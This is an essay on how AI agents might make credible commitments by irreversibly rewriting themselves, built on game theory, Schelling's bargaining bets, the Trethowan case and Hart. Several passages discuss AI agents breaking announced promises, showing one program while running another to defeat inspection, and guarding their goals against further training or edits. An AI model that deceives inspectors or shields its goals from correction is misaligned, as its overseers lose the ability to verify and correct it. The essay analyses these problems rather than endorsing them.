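# Irreversible self-modification and credible commitment by AI agents

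## Why a commitment fails if it can be undone

In game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, a commitment is a step an agent takes that either prevents it from changing course later or penalizes it for doing so. A company can commit by signing a contract with a penalty clause, and an army can commit by burning the bridge behind it. These steps are meant to influence others. A supplier who knows that the company would pay heavily for cancelling can start work before being paid, and an enemy who sees the burnt bridge knows that the army will not retreat. Commitments support threats as well as promises. Without them, parties who could both gain from a deal often fail to reach one.

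A commitment is credible when the other side believes it, on evidence good enough to act on. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that an actor commits itself when reneging would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off, and that the commitment becomes credible when others believe the actor will follow through. A commitment and others' belief in it can each exist without the other. An agent that binds itself in secret gains nothing, because nobody changes course over a step they don't know about. If an agent has only persuaded others to trust it, that trust lasts until the first time it can gain by cheating.

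AI agents can commit themselves in a way that people cannot, through self-modification. This means changing their own code, goals, decision procedure or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine its behaviour). Someone who promises to repay a debt will still be tempted later to keep the money, but an AI that can rewrite its own decision procedure could turn itself into an agent that repays. In a smaller example from Hammond and colleagues, an AI system could commit itself to erasing private information, whereas people cannot reliably forget at will.

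An agent that can rewrite itself to make a commitment can also rewrite itself to undo it. Reversion means undoing a self-modification, either by rewriting it or by restoring an earlier version. The reversion cost is what the agent loses by undoing its commitment, and a commitment is fully irreversible if the agent can't undo it no matter how much it is willing to lose. An agent might promise never to revert, but it may be able to undo that promise too. This problem is older than AI. In 1956, the economist Thomas Schelling described a house buyer's bet that a third party could cancel.

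### Why a promise is not yet a commitment

A bare promise can be taken back without penalty, and game theorists call such statements cheap talk. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept such promises in six standard games for three to five players. Each model read the rules and payoffs, saw every player's public announcement, including its own, and then chose its move in private. Departing from an announcement carried no penalty beyond the game's own payoffs. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and in games with only two possible moves they took individually profitable departures at rates above 70%. Their written reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

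These figures are limited because the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models never broke promises they had chosen to make. Shi and colleagues expect that models would break their own promises too, but they left that test to later work. Newer models may also behave differently. The experiment does show that an announcement with no penalty attached left these models largely free to follow the payoffs.

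A promise can also fail when the agent has no temptation to break it. A chatbot that answers "I will remind you tomorrow" may be unable to run again until the user next writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave several models 293 requests that invite such promises. Without tools or information about what their software could do, four small models promised the impossible or claimed to have already done it in 45.9% of responses. A frontier model did so in 4.4%. Even when a suitable tool was available, every model sometimes made the promise without calling the tool. Tang and colleagues call a promise "anchored" when the agent makes the necessary tool call in the same turn.

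The distinction applies to self-modification as well as to reminders and callbacks. An agent that only announces a rewrite can send exactly the same message as one that has rewritten itself.

### What is special about software

A software agent, or whoever runs it, can routinely edit the agent's code, copy it and restore an old version, whereas a person cannot return to the character they had a week ago.

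AI agents can already edit themselves in limited ways. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system by Zhang and colleagues in which a "meta agent" improves a "task agent" by rewriting its prompts, the written instructions that steer the underlying language model. The meta agent can also rewrite its own prompts. Three other models tried in the same system produced only empty or broken edits. Even when the edits work, the changes are shallow, and they are easy to reverse because anyone who kept the old instructions can put them back.

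When an agent rewrites one copy of itself, other copies don't change, so an earlier version may survive elsewhere. Hammond and colleagues call easy duplication a fundamental fact about software-based AI, one that lets developers spread the cost of training over millions of running instances.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "rollbacks", tools that void or undo an agent's actions, for cases such as a malfunctioning agent that makes wrong payments. It cites a runtime by Patil and colleagues that can return to a previously saved state. If such a tool can also restore the agent itself to an earlier state, it can erase a commitment along with a malfunction. The paper also mentions that even if an agent's weights are changed to commit it to some action, the user can still shut the agent down.

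Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues point out in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) that source code determines an AI agent's behaviour, so another party can sometimes predict it by reading the code or running a copy in a simulated environment. This gives software an advantage over human borrowers, who can't offer a lender anything like it. How much this helps the lender depends on how much the borrower could gain by cheating.

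### The loan example

Two parties, A and B, can trade once. B can give A 10 units, which A turns into 30 because A has a use for them that B lacks. A then returns either 15 units or nothing.

| What happens | A ends with | B's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| B refuses to lend | 0 | 0 |
| B lends, A returns 15 | 15 | +5 |
| B lends, A keeps everything | 30 | −10 |

Game theorists solve such a problem by working backward from the last choice. Suppose that B has already lent. A can now end up with 15 by repaying or 30 by not repaying, and if it cares only about its own units, it keeps the 30. B can work this out before lending, so it expects to lose 10 if it lends and refuses. Neither gains anything, although an honest trade would have left A better off by 15 and B by 5. Even if A sincerely wants to trade, this doesn't help, because A will want to keep the money once B has lent it and can no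 longer refuse.

McCabe, Rigdon and Smith analyze a similar game with dollar payoffs. The first player can take a safe $20 or let the second player choose between splitting $50 evenly and taking $30 while leaving the first player $15. The second player would take the $30, so the first player, foreseeing this, takes the $20.

People often do better than the argument predicts. The tripled transfer comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995), in which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe describe an experiment that excluded reputation, contracts and punishment. They still concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour. The argument therefore depends on assuming that A is self-interested, and an AI need not be.

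### How much a reversion must cost

Now suppose A rewrites its code before the loan to return 15 units whenever B lends 10. The rewrite changes only this rule, and A otherwise still cares about how many units it ends up with.

A ends with 15 if it keeps the rewrite, and with 30 minus the reversion cost if it reverts. With a cost of 10, reverting leaves A with 20, so it reverts. A does the same at any cost below 15. B can do this calculation too, so it refuses, just as it refused the unmodified agent, and A gains nothing from the rewrite.

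If reverting costs A more than 15, A prefers to repay. At a cost of 18, for example, cheating would leave A with only 12. The obstacle to reverting does not have to be in the code. A could use escrow, an ordinary commitment device in which a third party holds a deposit. A deposit of 18 units that A forfeits by reverting would work equally well, as long as A cannot get it back some other way.

The figure of 15 applies only to this loan. If A borrowed 100 units on the same terms, the gain from cheating would rise to 150, so an obstacle that makes a small loan safe may not protect a large one. The same problem arises if ten lenders each lend A 10 units, all relying on the same rewrite. A single reversion frees A from all ten debts, so A pays the reversion cost once and gains 150. Each lender therefore needs to know what A owes the others.

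The reversion cost also has to exceed the gain from cheating for as long as A is tempted, from when B hands over the units until A repays. A lock that costs 50 to break today and 5 next month is no use for a loan due next month, since A can wait and break it then.

### How sure B must be

B will seldom know the reversion cost exactly. Let p be the probability that B puts on reversion. B gains 5 with probability 1 − p and loses 10 with probability p, so its expected result is

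5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p.

This is at least 0 when p is at most 1/3. At p = 0.2 B expects to gain 2 units and lends; at p = 0.5 it expects to lose 2.5 and refuses. (The sum assumes that B cares only about its average result. A more cautious B would demand a lower p.)

A lender who stands to gain g or lose l can accept a chance of betrayal no higher than g/(g + l), so she needs better evidence of cooperation when the loss is larger relative to the gain. In a harsher version from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice may lend $100,000 to a robot that acts for Bob. She gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. She can trust it only if it cooperates with a probability of at least 100/120, or about 83%, which means at most a one-in-six chance of betrayal.

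Their paper also shows how a borrower can exploit the threshold. Suppose Alice can pay to learn how likely Bob's robot is to cooperate, but not whether it actually will. Bob has no reason to supply a robot that always cooperates, because Alice would still lend to one that cooperates less often, down to the threshold. In the loan example, A would rewrite itself to repay with probability 2/3, so A would average 20 units and B would average 0. If inspecting A cost B anything, B would lose on average. Kovařík and colleagues find that this trust game has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and in it Alice declines to lend.

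Inspection works better when it reveals the other agent's actual move. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies the case where one agent pays to simulate another and learns what it will do. Both agents can do better than they would without inspection, but some cheating remains because B would stop paying for inspections if it always found A honest. In the loan example, with an inspection fee of 0.5 units, A ends up cheating 5% of the time and B inspects half the time. B averages 4.25 units, close to the 5 it would get if A were fully trustworthy.

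### Can it revert, would it want to, and can the other side tell?

These are three separate questions about any commitment by self-modification, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Whether a self-modification can be reversed depends on what everyone with access to the agent can do, including the company that hosts it. An owner with a backup can restore the old version, whatever the new version's code contains. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents.

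An agent has a reason to undo its rewrite only if it would gain more by cheating than it would spend on the reversal. If reverting costs 40 units and cheating gains 15, B can safely lend to the agent even though the commitment is reversible. Full irreversibility is necessary only when nobody can set an upper limit on what the agent might someday gain by cheating. An agent whose rewrite changed what it cares about may not want to revert even if reverting is free, since it may no longer count the extra 15 units as a gain.

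An irreversible commitment is wasted if the other side lacks evidence that it is irreversible. Suppose that A has made reversion impossible but cannot prove it, and B puts the chance of reversion at one half. B refuses to lend, and both get 0. If B instead lends because it wrongly believes that A cannot revert, B loses 10 units. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), reading an agent's code does not solve this problem if the reader cannot inspect all of the code or the agent can modify it after the inspection. For example, B might check every line at noon and lend at one o'clock to an agent that changed itself back in between. B also could not learn from inspecting the new code whether an old copy exists on another machine.

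## A house buyer's bet that a third party can cancel

People bargaining over a price often claim to have reached their limit, and the other side often has good reason to doubt them. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can make such a claim believable by giving up his own freedom to go further. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that the idea came to him as a graduate student reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and that he then kept seeing examples of it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, notes that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on whether someone can make a firm commitment.

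### How the bet changes the buyer's incentives

A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000, which the seller would accept if he could get no more. The buyer announces that $16,000 is his limit. The seller doesn't believe him, because at $18,000 the buyer would still come out $2,000 ahead.

Schelling advises the buyer to make the claim true. If the buyer likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business. The house would then be worth only $16,000 to him, but he would gain nothing from the lower price. A better option is a bet, in which the buyer signs an enforceable agreement with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house.

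| Price | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| $18,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | −$5,000 |

With the bet in place, the buyer would lose money at any price above $16,000 and would rather walk away. The seller must now choose between $16,000 and no sale. He accepts unless he is angry enough to keep the house out of spite, and in either case the buyer doesn't pay the forfeit.

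The forfeit has to be more than $4,000, which is what the buyer would gain by buying at just over $16,000 with no bet. With a forfeit of only $3,000, the seller could hold out for almost $17,000 and the buyer would still agree. The $4,000 therefore sets the minimum reversion cost here, as the 15 units did in the loan example.

The buyer must not be able to cancel the bet himself. If he could, the seller would hold out for $18,000, and the buyer would cancel the bet and pay. The seller must also know about the bet before he settles on a price. Schelling calls an invisible commitment a needless surrender of flexibility. If the buyer bets in secret and the seller holds out for $18,000, the buyer has to refuse, and a sale that both men wanted falls through.

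### Buying out the third party

The bet helps the buyer at the seller's expense, so the seller has a reason to get rid of it. Schelling pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and say that he will otherwise sell the house for $16,000. The third party does better to take the money, because if he refuses, the house sells for $16,000 and he collects nothing.

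If the seller pays $200 for the release, the buyer loses his excuse for refusing to pay more and would again pay up to $20,000. If the two then settle at $18,000, the seller is $1,800 better off than under the bet. The third party may ask for more than $200, since the release could be worth as much as $4,000 to the seller. All three are then bargaining over the $4,000 that the buyer and seller were bargaining over before. Economists call this renegotiation, in which those with the power to free someone from a commitment agree to do so.

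Schelling explains the weakness by distinguishing a "transfer cost" from a "real cost". The $5,000 forfeit is a transfer cost because it would only move money from the buyer to the third party. The buyer, seller and third party together would be no poorer, so they can always find a way to cancel it that leaves none of them worse off. A real cost uses something up. If the seller had to spend $1,000 on travel to reach the third party, that money would be gone whatever they agreed. The buyer's commitment would be irrevocable to that extent, because the seller would make the trip only if he expected to raise the price by more than $1,000.

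The buyer can raise the real cost of releasing him by making fifty bets of $100 with different people instead of one bet of $5,000. If the seller has to spend $80 to find and deal with each bettor, releasing the buyer completely costs $4,000, which is the most the seller could gain. A partial release doesn't help the seller either. He would need thirty releases to make $18,000 acceptable to the buyer, and these would cost $2,400 but raise the price by only $2,000.

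Distance and numbers may protect software agents less than they protected a house buyer in 1956. A program could contact fifty other programs in seconds and pay each a small sum, so collecting the releases might take almost no time or money.

Schelling's other remedy does not depend on distance. He imagines a firm with only one possible trading partner. Suppose the two can make a joint profit of 100. The firm sells an outside investor the right to a royalty on its output, set so high that the firm breaks even only if the partner gives up the entire profit. The partner sees the contract and gives in, because the alternative is no trade. The investor collects 100, and the firm keeps the lump sum, perhaps 95, that the investor paid in advance.

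The partner could undo this scheme by telling the investor to give up half of the royalty or receive nothing. An investor with a single contract would probably agree. Schelling therefore suggests an institution that buys many such royalties and depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. If it gave in once, firms would stop selling it royalties, so it has a reason to refuse even when that loses money on the current contract. The protection depends on how much future business the institution stands to lose, and on the partner knowing its record.

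A promise is easier to protect from a buyout than the house buyer's demand is. In the loan example, A's deposit could go to B if it is forfeited. B would then have to agree to any release, and would not do so cheaply. The house buyer can't use this arrangement, because the seller is the person who wants him released.

### Models in which backing down has a price

Schelling reasoned from cases, while later economists built mathematical models in which a bargainer can back down from a demand but suffers a loss for doing so. For example, Dutta (2012) notes in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* that a union leader who accepts less than she announced may lose her job. Economists call this loss a revoking cost, which is a kind of reversion cost.

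Vincent Crawford published an early model of this kind in 1982. Two players each demand a share of a pie at the same time. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each player decides whether to back down. The players don't know the penalty for backing down when they make their demands, and afterwards each learns only his or her own penalty. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that the players may fail to agree, and that if high penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

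It may seem odd that unreliable commitments lead to failed bargains. A simpler version that Dutta analyzed helps to explain why. Backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole pie is worth, and both players learn both costs once they have made their demands. Let q be the probability that a player faces the high cost and is stuck with her demand, with each player's luck independent of the other's. Suppose that the other player asks for half of the pie, and she considers asking for nearly all of it. If she is stuck and the other player is not, the other player gives in and she gets nearly everything. If she is not stuck, she can back down for free and take the half that the other player left her. If both are stuck, she gets nothing. Her expected share is at least about

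q(1 − q) + ½(1 − q).

This is more than ½ whenever q is between 0 and ½. At q = 0.2, when a commitment holds only one time in five, it is 0.56, so she does better by overreaching than by asking for half. The other player can reason in the same way, and if both overreach, there is a 4% chance that both are stuck and the pie is wasted. At q = 0.6 her expected share falls to 0.44, because she is too likely to face an opponent who can't move.

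Dutta found a different result when the cost of revoking a commitment can also take any value in between. If both players face the same cost and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down, no equilibrium ends in disagreement. A larger demand now makes it harder for the opponent to give in, which discourages players from asking for too much.

In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), the players know the costs of backing down from the start, and these costs rise the further a player retreats. If their demands clash, a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, divides the pie, taking these costs into account. Muthoo proved that, under certain assumptions about the costs, the game has only one equilibrium and a player's share rises with her marginal cost of backing down (the cost of conceding a little more).

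Dutta's variant of this model is easy to calculate. Player 1 loses k₁ units for every unit by which she falls short of her demand, and player 2 loses k₂. After a clash, each player either sticks to the demand or accepts what the other has left. In equilibrium the players make demands that exactly use up the pie, and player 1's share lies between

k₁/(1 + k₁ + k₂) and (1 + k₁)/(1 + k₁ + k₂).

If the pie is 100 units and both costs are 1, player 1 gets between 33 and 67. If her cost rises to 4 while player 2's stays at 1, she gets between 67 and 83. When both costs are very high, only their ratio matters. For example, if her cost is 40 and player 2's is 10, she gets between 78 and 80.

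However, player 1 can't simply demand 90. Suppose she does so when both costs are 1, and player 2 responds by demanding 50. The demands exceed the pie by 40. Player 2 would get 10 by backing down and pay 40, so he prefers no deal. Player 1 would get 50 and pay 40, which leaves her with 10, so she backs down. She ends up with much less than she could have had by asking for 60, because her demand made giving in worse for player 2 than no deal.

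In many models of commitment, the modeller decides who commits first. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav (2008) wanted the model to determine this instead. Their players announce what they intend to do on a fixed date and can change their announcements as often as they like before then. Changing is free at the start, but the cost rises steadily until it exceeds any possible gain.

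In one of their examples, a company that already serves a market, called the incumbent, faces a possible entrant. Each cell lists the incumbent's profit first and the entrant's second.

| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Incumbent does not fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

The game runs from time 0 to time 20, and a change at time t reduces the payoff of the player who makes it by t units. If the entrant has announced entry and the incumbent has announced a fight, each wants the other to give way. The incumbent would gain 3 by giving way, so it won't do so after time 3. The entrant would gain 10, so it would still give way until time 10. The incumbent can therefore hold out longer.

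Just before time 5, an incumbent that has not yet announced a fight would pay almost 5 units to do so if the entrant were still planning to enter. The entrant would then leave, and the incumbent would end up with slightly more than the 5 it gets by tolerating entry. The entrant foresees this and stays out from the beginning, so the incumbent makes 12 without announcing a fight or paying for a change of plan.

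Caruana and Einav proved that in games with two players, each with two possible actions, the outcome does not depend on who moves first or exactly when, as long as both can revise their plans often enough. They extended this finding to two-player games with more actions, but it can fail with three or more players.

They also describe a game in which a player profits by making a commitment and later paying to undo it. Player 1 has a favourite action, but if it announces this action at once, player 2's best response leaves player 1 with only 1 unit. Player 1 instead announces an action that would give it nothing, and waits until player 2 has settled on a more helpful response and would have to pay 7 units to change. Player 1 then pays 7 to switch to its favourite action, receives 13 and keeps 6. Player 2 can foresee the switch from the start but still has no better response.

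As in the loan example, commitments in these models can work without being fully irreversible. In Dutta's formula, a higher cost always helps, but by less and less. Against an opponent with a cost of 1, raising player 1's cost from 4 to 10 lifts her lowest equilibrium share from 67 to 83, but raising it further to 100 adds only another 15.

The models do not address Schelling's objection, though. In them, a player who backs down loses the revoking cost, and no third party can waive it in return for a payment. The results therefore apply to costs that no one can waive. If the penalty is a payment to someone who can be bought off, the bargainer's position is weaker than the formulas imply.

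### When a secret contract can replace a public one

The buyer could also cheat by showing the seller the recorded bet while hiding a letter in which the third party cancels it. A seller who suspects this has no reason to settle for $16,000.

The same problem affects people who bargain through a delegate. Schelling considered a buyer acting for a board of directors that has authorized him to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. This works as well as the bet if the seller can see the instructions and can see that nobody can change them in time.

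Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a delegate's contract cannot serve as a commitment when the other side can't see it, at least when two conditions hold and everyone knows they do. First, some contract must be able to solve the usual problems of employing a delegate, such as getting her to work hard when nobody is watching. Second, the employer and the delegate must value income and effort in the same way.

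Suppose the house buyer sends a lawyer whose public contract fines her $5,000 if she pays more than $16,000, but the buyer can secretly replace that contract with another. The seller asks for $18,000. The seller can't see the secret terms, so they can't affect his price. The buyer would gain $2,000 by accepting, so he wants a secret contract that lets the lawyer pay. The seller can work this out, so the public contract gives him no reason to lower his price. He might still settle for less, but only for reasons that would also apply if the buyer had come in person.

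Katz thought his two conditions would usually fail in practice. When they fail, terms that he describes as meant only to motivate the delegate or share risk with her can also commit her in her dealings with others. For example, a company might pay its sales manager on commission because it can't observe how hard she works. The commission also makes her fight harder for customers, and rivals can count on this because the company has its own reason to keep paying the commission.

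Public contracts can sometimes have an effect even if the parties can secretly renegotiate them. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, studied two delegates who know things about themselves that their employers don't. The employers announce the contracts publicly but can always change them in secret. Whether the announcements have any effect depends partly on how one delegate's best action changes with the other's action, and partly on how much the rival delegate's actions directly help or harm each employer.

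An AI that displays one program while keeping another ready to run creates much the same problem as the lawyer with two contracts. The displayed program is like the public contract, and the program that will make the decision is like the secret one, so reading the displayed program does not protect a lender. The AI may be even harder to trust than the lawyer. A secret contract needs a second person's signature, and that person might talk or go to court, but an owner can replace a program without anyone else's consent.

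Katz's exception suggests that the lender could still be helped by evidence that the owner has reasons unrelated to the loan to keep the displayed program. For example, if hundreds of other customers depend on that program and would leave if its behaviour changed, replacing it would be expensive. But this reassures the lender only if the owner can't run a different program just for this loan.

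## A law written to prevent its own repeal

The house buyer could not cancel his bet without the other bettor's agreement, but an agent that commits itself by rewriting its own code may not need anyone's agreement to rewrite it again. Philosophers and lawyers faced this problem long before programmers did, because a ruler who makes a law can also repeal it.

In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the laws of the state. A sovereign who finds a law troublesome can repeal it, and so was never bound by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes his conclusion: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

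The sovereign can't escape this by passing a second law that forbids repealing the first, as the loan example shows. Suppose A can edit any line of its own code.

1. A adds a rule to return 15 units whenever B lends 10.
2. A can delete this rule after B has lent.
3. A adds another rule, which forbids deleting the repayment rule.
4. The new rule is also a line of code, so A can delete it and then delete the repayment rule.

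A could keep adding rules, each protecting the one before, but nothing would protect the latest. This is the regress of commitment, in which an agent that promises not to undo a commitment can undo that promise too, and so on.

Extra rules can still make reverting less worthwhile. If A lost 1 unit for each deletion, it would lose more by removing sixteen rules than the 15 it gains by cheating. But deleting a line of code takes almost no effort, and a program can delete a thousand lines about as easily as one.

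### Whether a promise to oneself can bind

Someone who owes a friend $5 has to pay unless the friend waives the debt, but someone who owes herself $5 can waive it whenever she likes. In the late 1950s, the philosopher Marcus Singer used this difference to argue that nobody can have a duty to herself. He reasoned that if one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against her and can release her by giving it up. A person with a duty to herself could therefore release herself from it, but Singer held that nobody can release herself from a duty. In his view, people who "promise themselves" something are only expressing their resolve.

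In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab discusses a reading of Hobbes by the philosopher Daniel Muñoz that helps explain what such a promise lacks. Suppose a sovereign has outlawed littering and has good reason not to break the law. This gives him a reason not to litter while the law stands, but no reason not to repeal it and then litter. Likewise, A's repayment rule gives it a reason not to keep the money while the rule is in place, but no reason not to delete the rule and then keep the money.

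Muñoz nevertheless thinks that duties to oneself are genuine. He compares them to duties owed to someone who will always release us if we ask. Even if he is right, a duty that the borrower can waive at will would give a lender little assurance.

The philosopher Paul Schofield replies to Hobbes and Singer by placing the two sides of the promise at different times. Someone might prefer playing video games to working on a paper, but regret it in two months when she has missed the deadline. According to Schofield, she can owe it to her later self to work. The later self could waive this duty, but she isn't there yet, so the present self can't release herself from it. Schofield also allows for duties to a past self.

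Schaab thinks this division into earlier and later selves has serious difficulties, and argues that a duty can bind a person who could waive it now. Part of his argument is an example in which a painter destroys his masterpiece because his brother ridiculed it, and later blames himself. If destroying the painting also cancelled the painter's duty to preserve it, so that he never had a reason to preserve it, his self-blame would be hard to understand.

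On Schofield's view, A could owe it to its earlier self to repay the loan, and that earlier self would no longer be there to waive the duty. But even if this duty is real, B needs evidence that A will act on it, because an A that cares only about its own units will still keep the money.

### The upper house of New South Wales

In 1929, the parliament of New South Wales, an Australian state, passed a law meant to be hard for later parliaments to repeal. The High Court of Australia's judgments in *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931) describe what followed.

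The parliament had a lower house, the Legislative Assembly, and an upper house, the Legislative Council. The 1929 law added section 7A to the state's constitution. It required a majority of those voting in a referendum to approve any bill to abolish the Council before the bill could be presented for royal assent, the last step in making a law. The referendum had to be held at least two months after both houses had passed the bill. Subsection 6 applied the same procedure to any bill to repeal or amend section 7A itself.

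Without subsection 6, a later government could have repealed the referendum requirement by an ordinary vote and then abolished the Council. Other legislatures had removed unprotected requirements this way. Queensland's constitution once required a two-thirds majority in the upper house for any change to that house, but the requirement did not cover its own repeal, and the Queensland parliament repealed it in 1908. New South Wales had similarly repealed, in 1857, the special majorities that its first constitution required for changes to the Council.

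By late 1930 there was a new parliament, and Jack Lang's government wanted to get rid of the Council. Both houses passed two bills, one to repeal section 7A and one to abolish the Council, and ministers intended to present both for royal assent without a referendum. The bills had started in the Council itself. Justice Rich thought its members had apparently voted for them in the belief that neither could lawfully receive assent until the voters had approved it.

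Two members of the Council then sued to stop the bills from going further. In December 1930, the state's Full Court ruled for them by four to one, as the Australian Press Association reported in *N.S.W. Upper House*. The High Court agreed by three to two in March 1931. The government appealed to the Privy Council in London and lost again in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932).

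The government's main argument, which resembled Hobbes's, was that a parliament that can make a law can repeal it, and that the parliament of 1929 could not bind the parliament of 1930. Chief Justice Gavan Duffy, who dissented in the High Court, largely agreed. He accepted that the 1929 law was valid, but thought the power used to introduce the referendum could also be used to remove it. Justice McTiernan, the other dissenter, quoted the historian James Bryce, who wrote that a law declaring another law unchangeable is itself an ordinary law that parliament can repeal in the ordinary way. In his view, the declaration adds a step and draws the public's attention to what parliament is doing, so it restrains parliament morally but not legally.

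The majority did not claim that a parliament can always bind itself. Justice Starke accepted the established rule that the British Parliament can restrict itself as much as it likes and remove the restrictions whenever it likes. But the parliament of New South Wales was subordinate, and its powers came from British statutes, including the Colonial Laws Validity Act of 1865. Section 5 of that Act allowed colonial legislatures to change their own constitution, powers and procedure, provided that they did so in the "manner and form" required by the law in force at the time, even if they had made that law themselves.

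The Privy Council called this the "master section" and decided the case on it. Section 7A, which required a referendum for its own repeal, was in force when the two houses passed the repeal bill. The 1865 Act therefore gave the parliament no power to repeal it without a referendum, and the bill would not have been a valid law even with royal assent.

Justice Dixon's judgment in the High Court deals most directly with the regress. He reasoned that if section 5 had given the parliament an indestructible power over its own powers, no restraint it imposed on itself could have been effective, because it could always have repealed the restraint or passed a law that contradicted it. The words about "manner and form" made some restraint possible, but they only allowed the parliament to decide how later parliaments must make certain laws. It could make repeal depend on a referendum, but it could not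 rule out repeal altogether.

The regress stopped at the 1865 Act because the parliament of New South Wales had not made that Act and could not amend it. The British Parliament could still undo the commitment by changing its own Act, and so could the voters of New South Wales, to whom section 7A gave the decision. By May 1933 the state had held a referendum on reforming the Council, and the Press Association reported in *New South Wales Bill* that the Full Court had refused to stop the Electoral Commissioner from certifying the result.

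The texts of section 7A and the 1865 Act were public, but they did not settle whether the commitment would hold. Three of the ten judges who heard the case in Australia thought it did not hold. Until the courts ruled, a Council member who relied on section 7A had to guess how they would interpret a clause of the 1865 Act.

### Hart's two kinds of omnipotence

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart examined the general problem with a comparison from theology. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he distinguished two ideas of an all-powerful God. Under what he called "continuing" omnipotence, God has the same powers at every moment and therefore cannot reduce them. Under "self-embracing" omnipotence, God can destroy his own omnipotence for the future, and Hart noted that God can exercise this kind of omnipotence only once.

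Hobbes assumed that anyone who can bind can also release. This is true of a lawmaker with continuing omnipotence, but one with self-embracing omnipotence could give up the power to release. Hart saw no logical reason why a parliament must have one kind rather than the other. Which kind it has depends on the rule its country's courts actually accept, and he thought British courts clearly accepted continuing omnipotence.

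He also described a device that falls between the two. Suppose that Parliament fixes a minimum wage for engineers and provides that no later bill on engineers' pay will have effect unless the Engineers' Union confirms it. Repealing this provision also requires the union's consent. In practice, this might fix the wage as firmly as a law that prohibited its own repeal for ever. British courts would ignore such a prohibition, but the union's veto is harder to dismiss, because Parliament could still legislate on engineers' pay and would only have changed who must agree.

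Hart set out the case for the veto in steps. Perhaps Parliament can permanently abolish the House of Lords. Perhaps it can abolish itself and hand all its powers to another body, such as the Manchester Corporation. If so, perhaps it can hand over only its power on a single subject, to a new body made up of itself and the union. Hart thought each step would persuade fewer lawyers than the one before, and that none was clearly right or wrong until a court had decided.

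"Full power over its own code" is ambiguous in the same way. An agent with continuing power can always edit every line, including any line that restricts editing, so no rule it writes can bind it. An agent with self-embracing power can also remove its own access to the code. After that it no longer has full power, and its repayment rule stays as it is. B has to find out which kind of agent it is dealing with. For a parliament, this depends on what judges accept, and for a program, it depends on which parts of the computer the program can write to and who controls the computer.

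A could also copy the engineers' arrangement by setting up its software to require B's digital signature for any change to the repayment rule or to the signature check itself. A would then need B's consent to release itself from the rule.

The Privy Council could declare that a repeal passed without a referendum was not a law, even if it had received royal assent. A computer, however, ordinarily runs whatever code is in its memory, including code that bypassed the signature check. If A can write to that memory without passing the check, the check is no better than the rule that forbade A to delete the repayment rule.

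Hart pointed out that no rule is guaranteed against repudiation, because people can always break it, and if enough of them do so for long enough, the rule ceases to exist. The 1865 Act protected the Council only as long as judges applied it and ministers obeyed the judges.

### Four ways the regress can stop

A rule can restrict its own repeal, as section 7A did. This closes the gap that Queensland used in 1908, but it doesn't answer Gavan Duffy's objection that whoever wrote the rule can remove it. Something else has to give the rule its force, which in New South Wales was the 1865 Act. The rule also has to cover every way of reaching the result it is meant to prevent. If A protects its repayment rule but not the part of its code that records who has lent it money, it can keep the rule and delete the record of the loan.

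An outside authority can hold the power to release the agent from its commitment. B then has to trust the authority, which might change its mind or, like Schelling's third party, sell the release. A company that hosts an AI agent could be this authority by refusing to let the agent edit itself. But B would have to trust the company to keep refusing, and the company could change its policy, just as the British Parliament could have amended the 1865 Act. If the company also owns the agent and shares in its profits, it has much the same reason to cheat B as the agent does.

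The agent can physically lose the ability to revert. If nobody can write to the code any more, no further rule is needed to stop them from changing it. B is still exposed to anyone who kept a copy of the old version and can run it in place of the new one. Both parties are also exposed to mistakes. Suppose A meant to return 15 units on a loan of 10 but wrote the rule so that it returns 15 on a loan of any size. B loses 85 on a loan of 100, and A cannot correct the rule even if both of them want it to.

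Finally, the agent may have no wish to revert. It can keep full power over its code and never use that power to cheat, because it no longer values what it would gain. An agent with such goals may also protect them, since changing them would make repayment less likely. But it can still revert, so if an owner's edit or further training changes its goals, it can cheat at once. B also cannot check the agent's goals as easily as it can test whether a file accepts changes, and an agent that plans to keep the money has every reason to claim that it wants to repay.

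## An AI that changes its goals so that it will not want to change back

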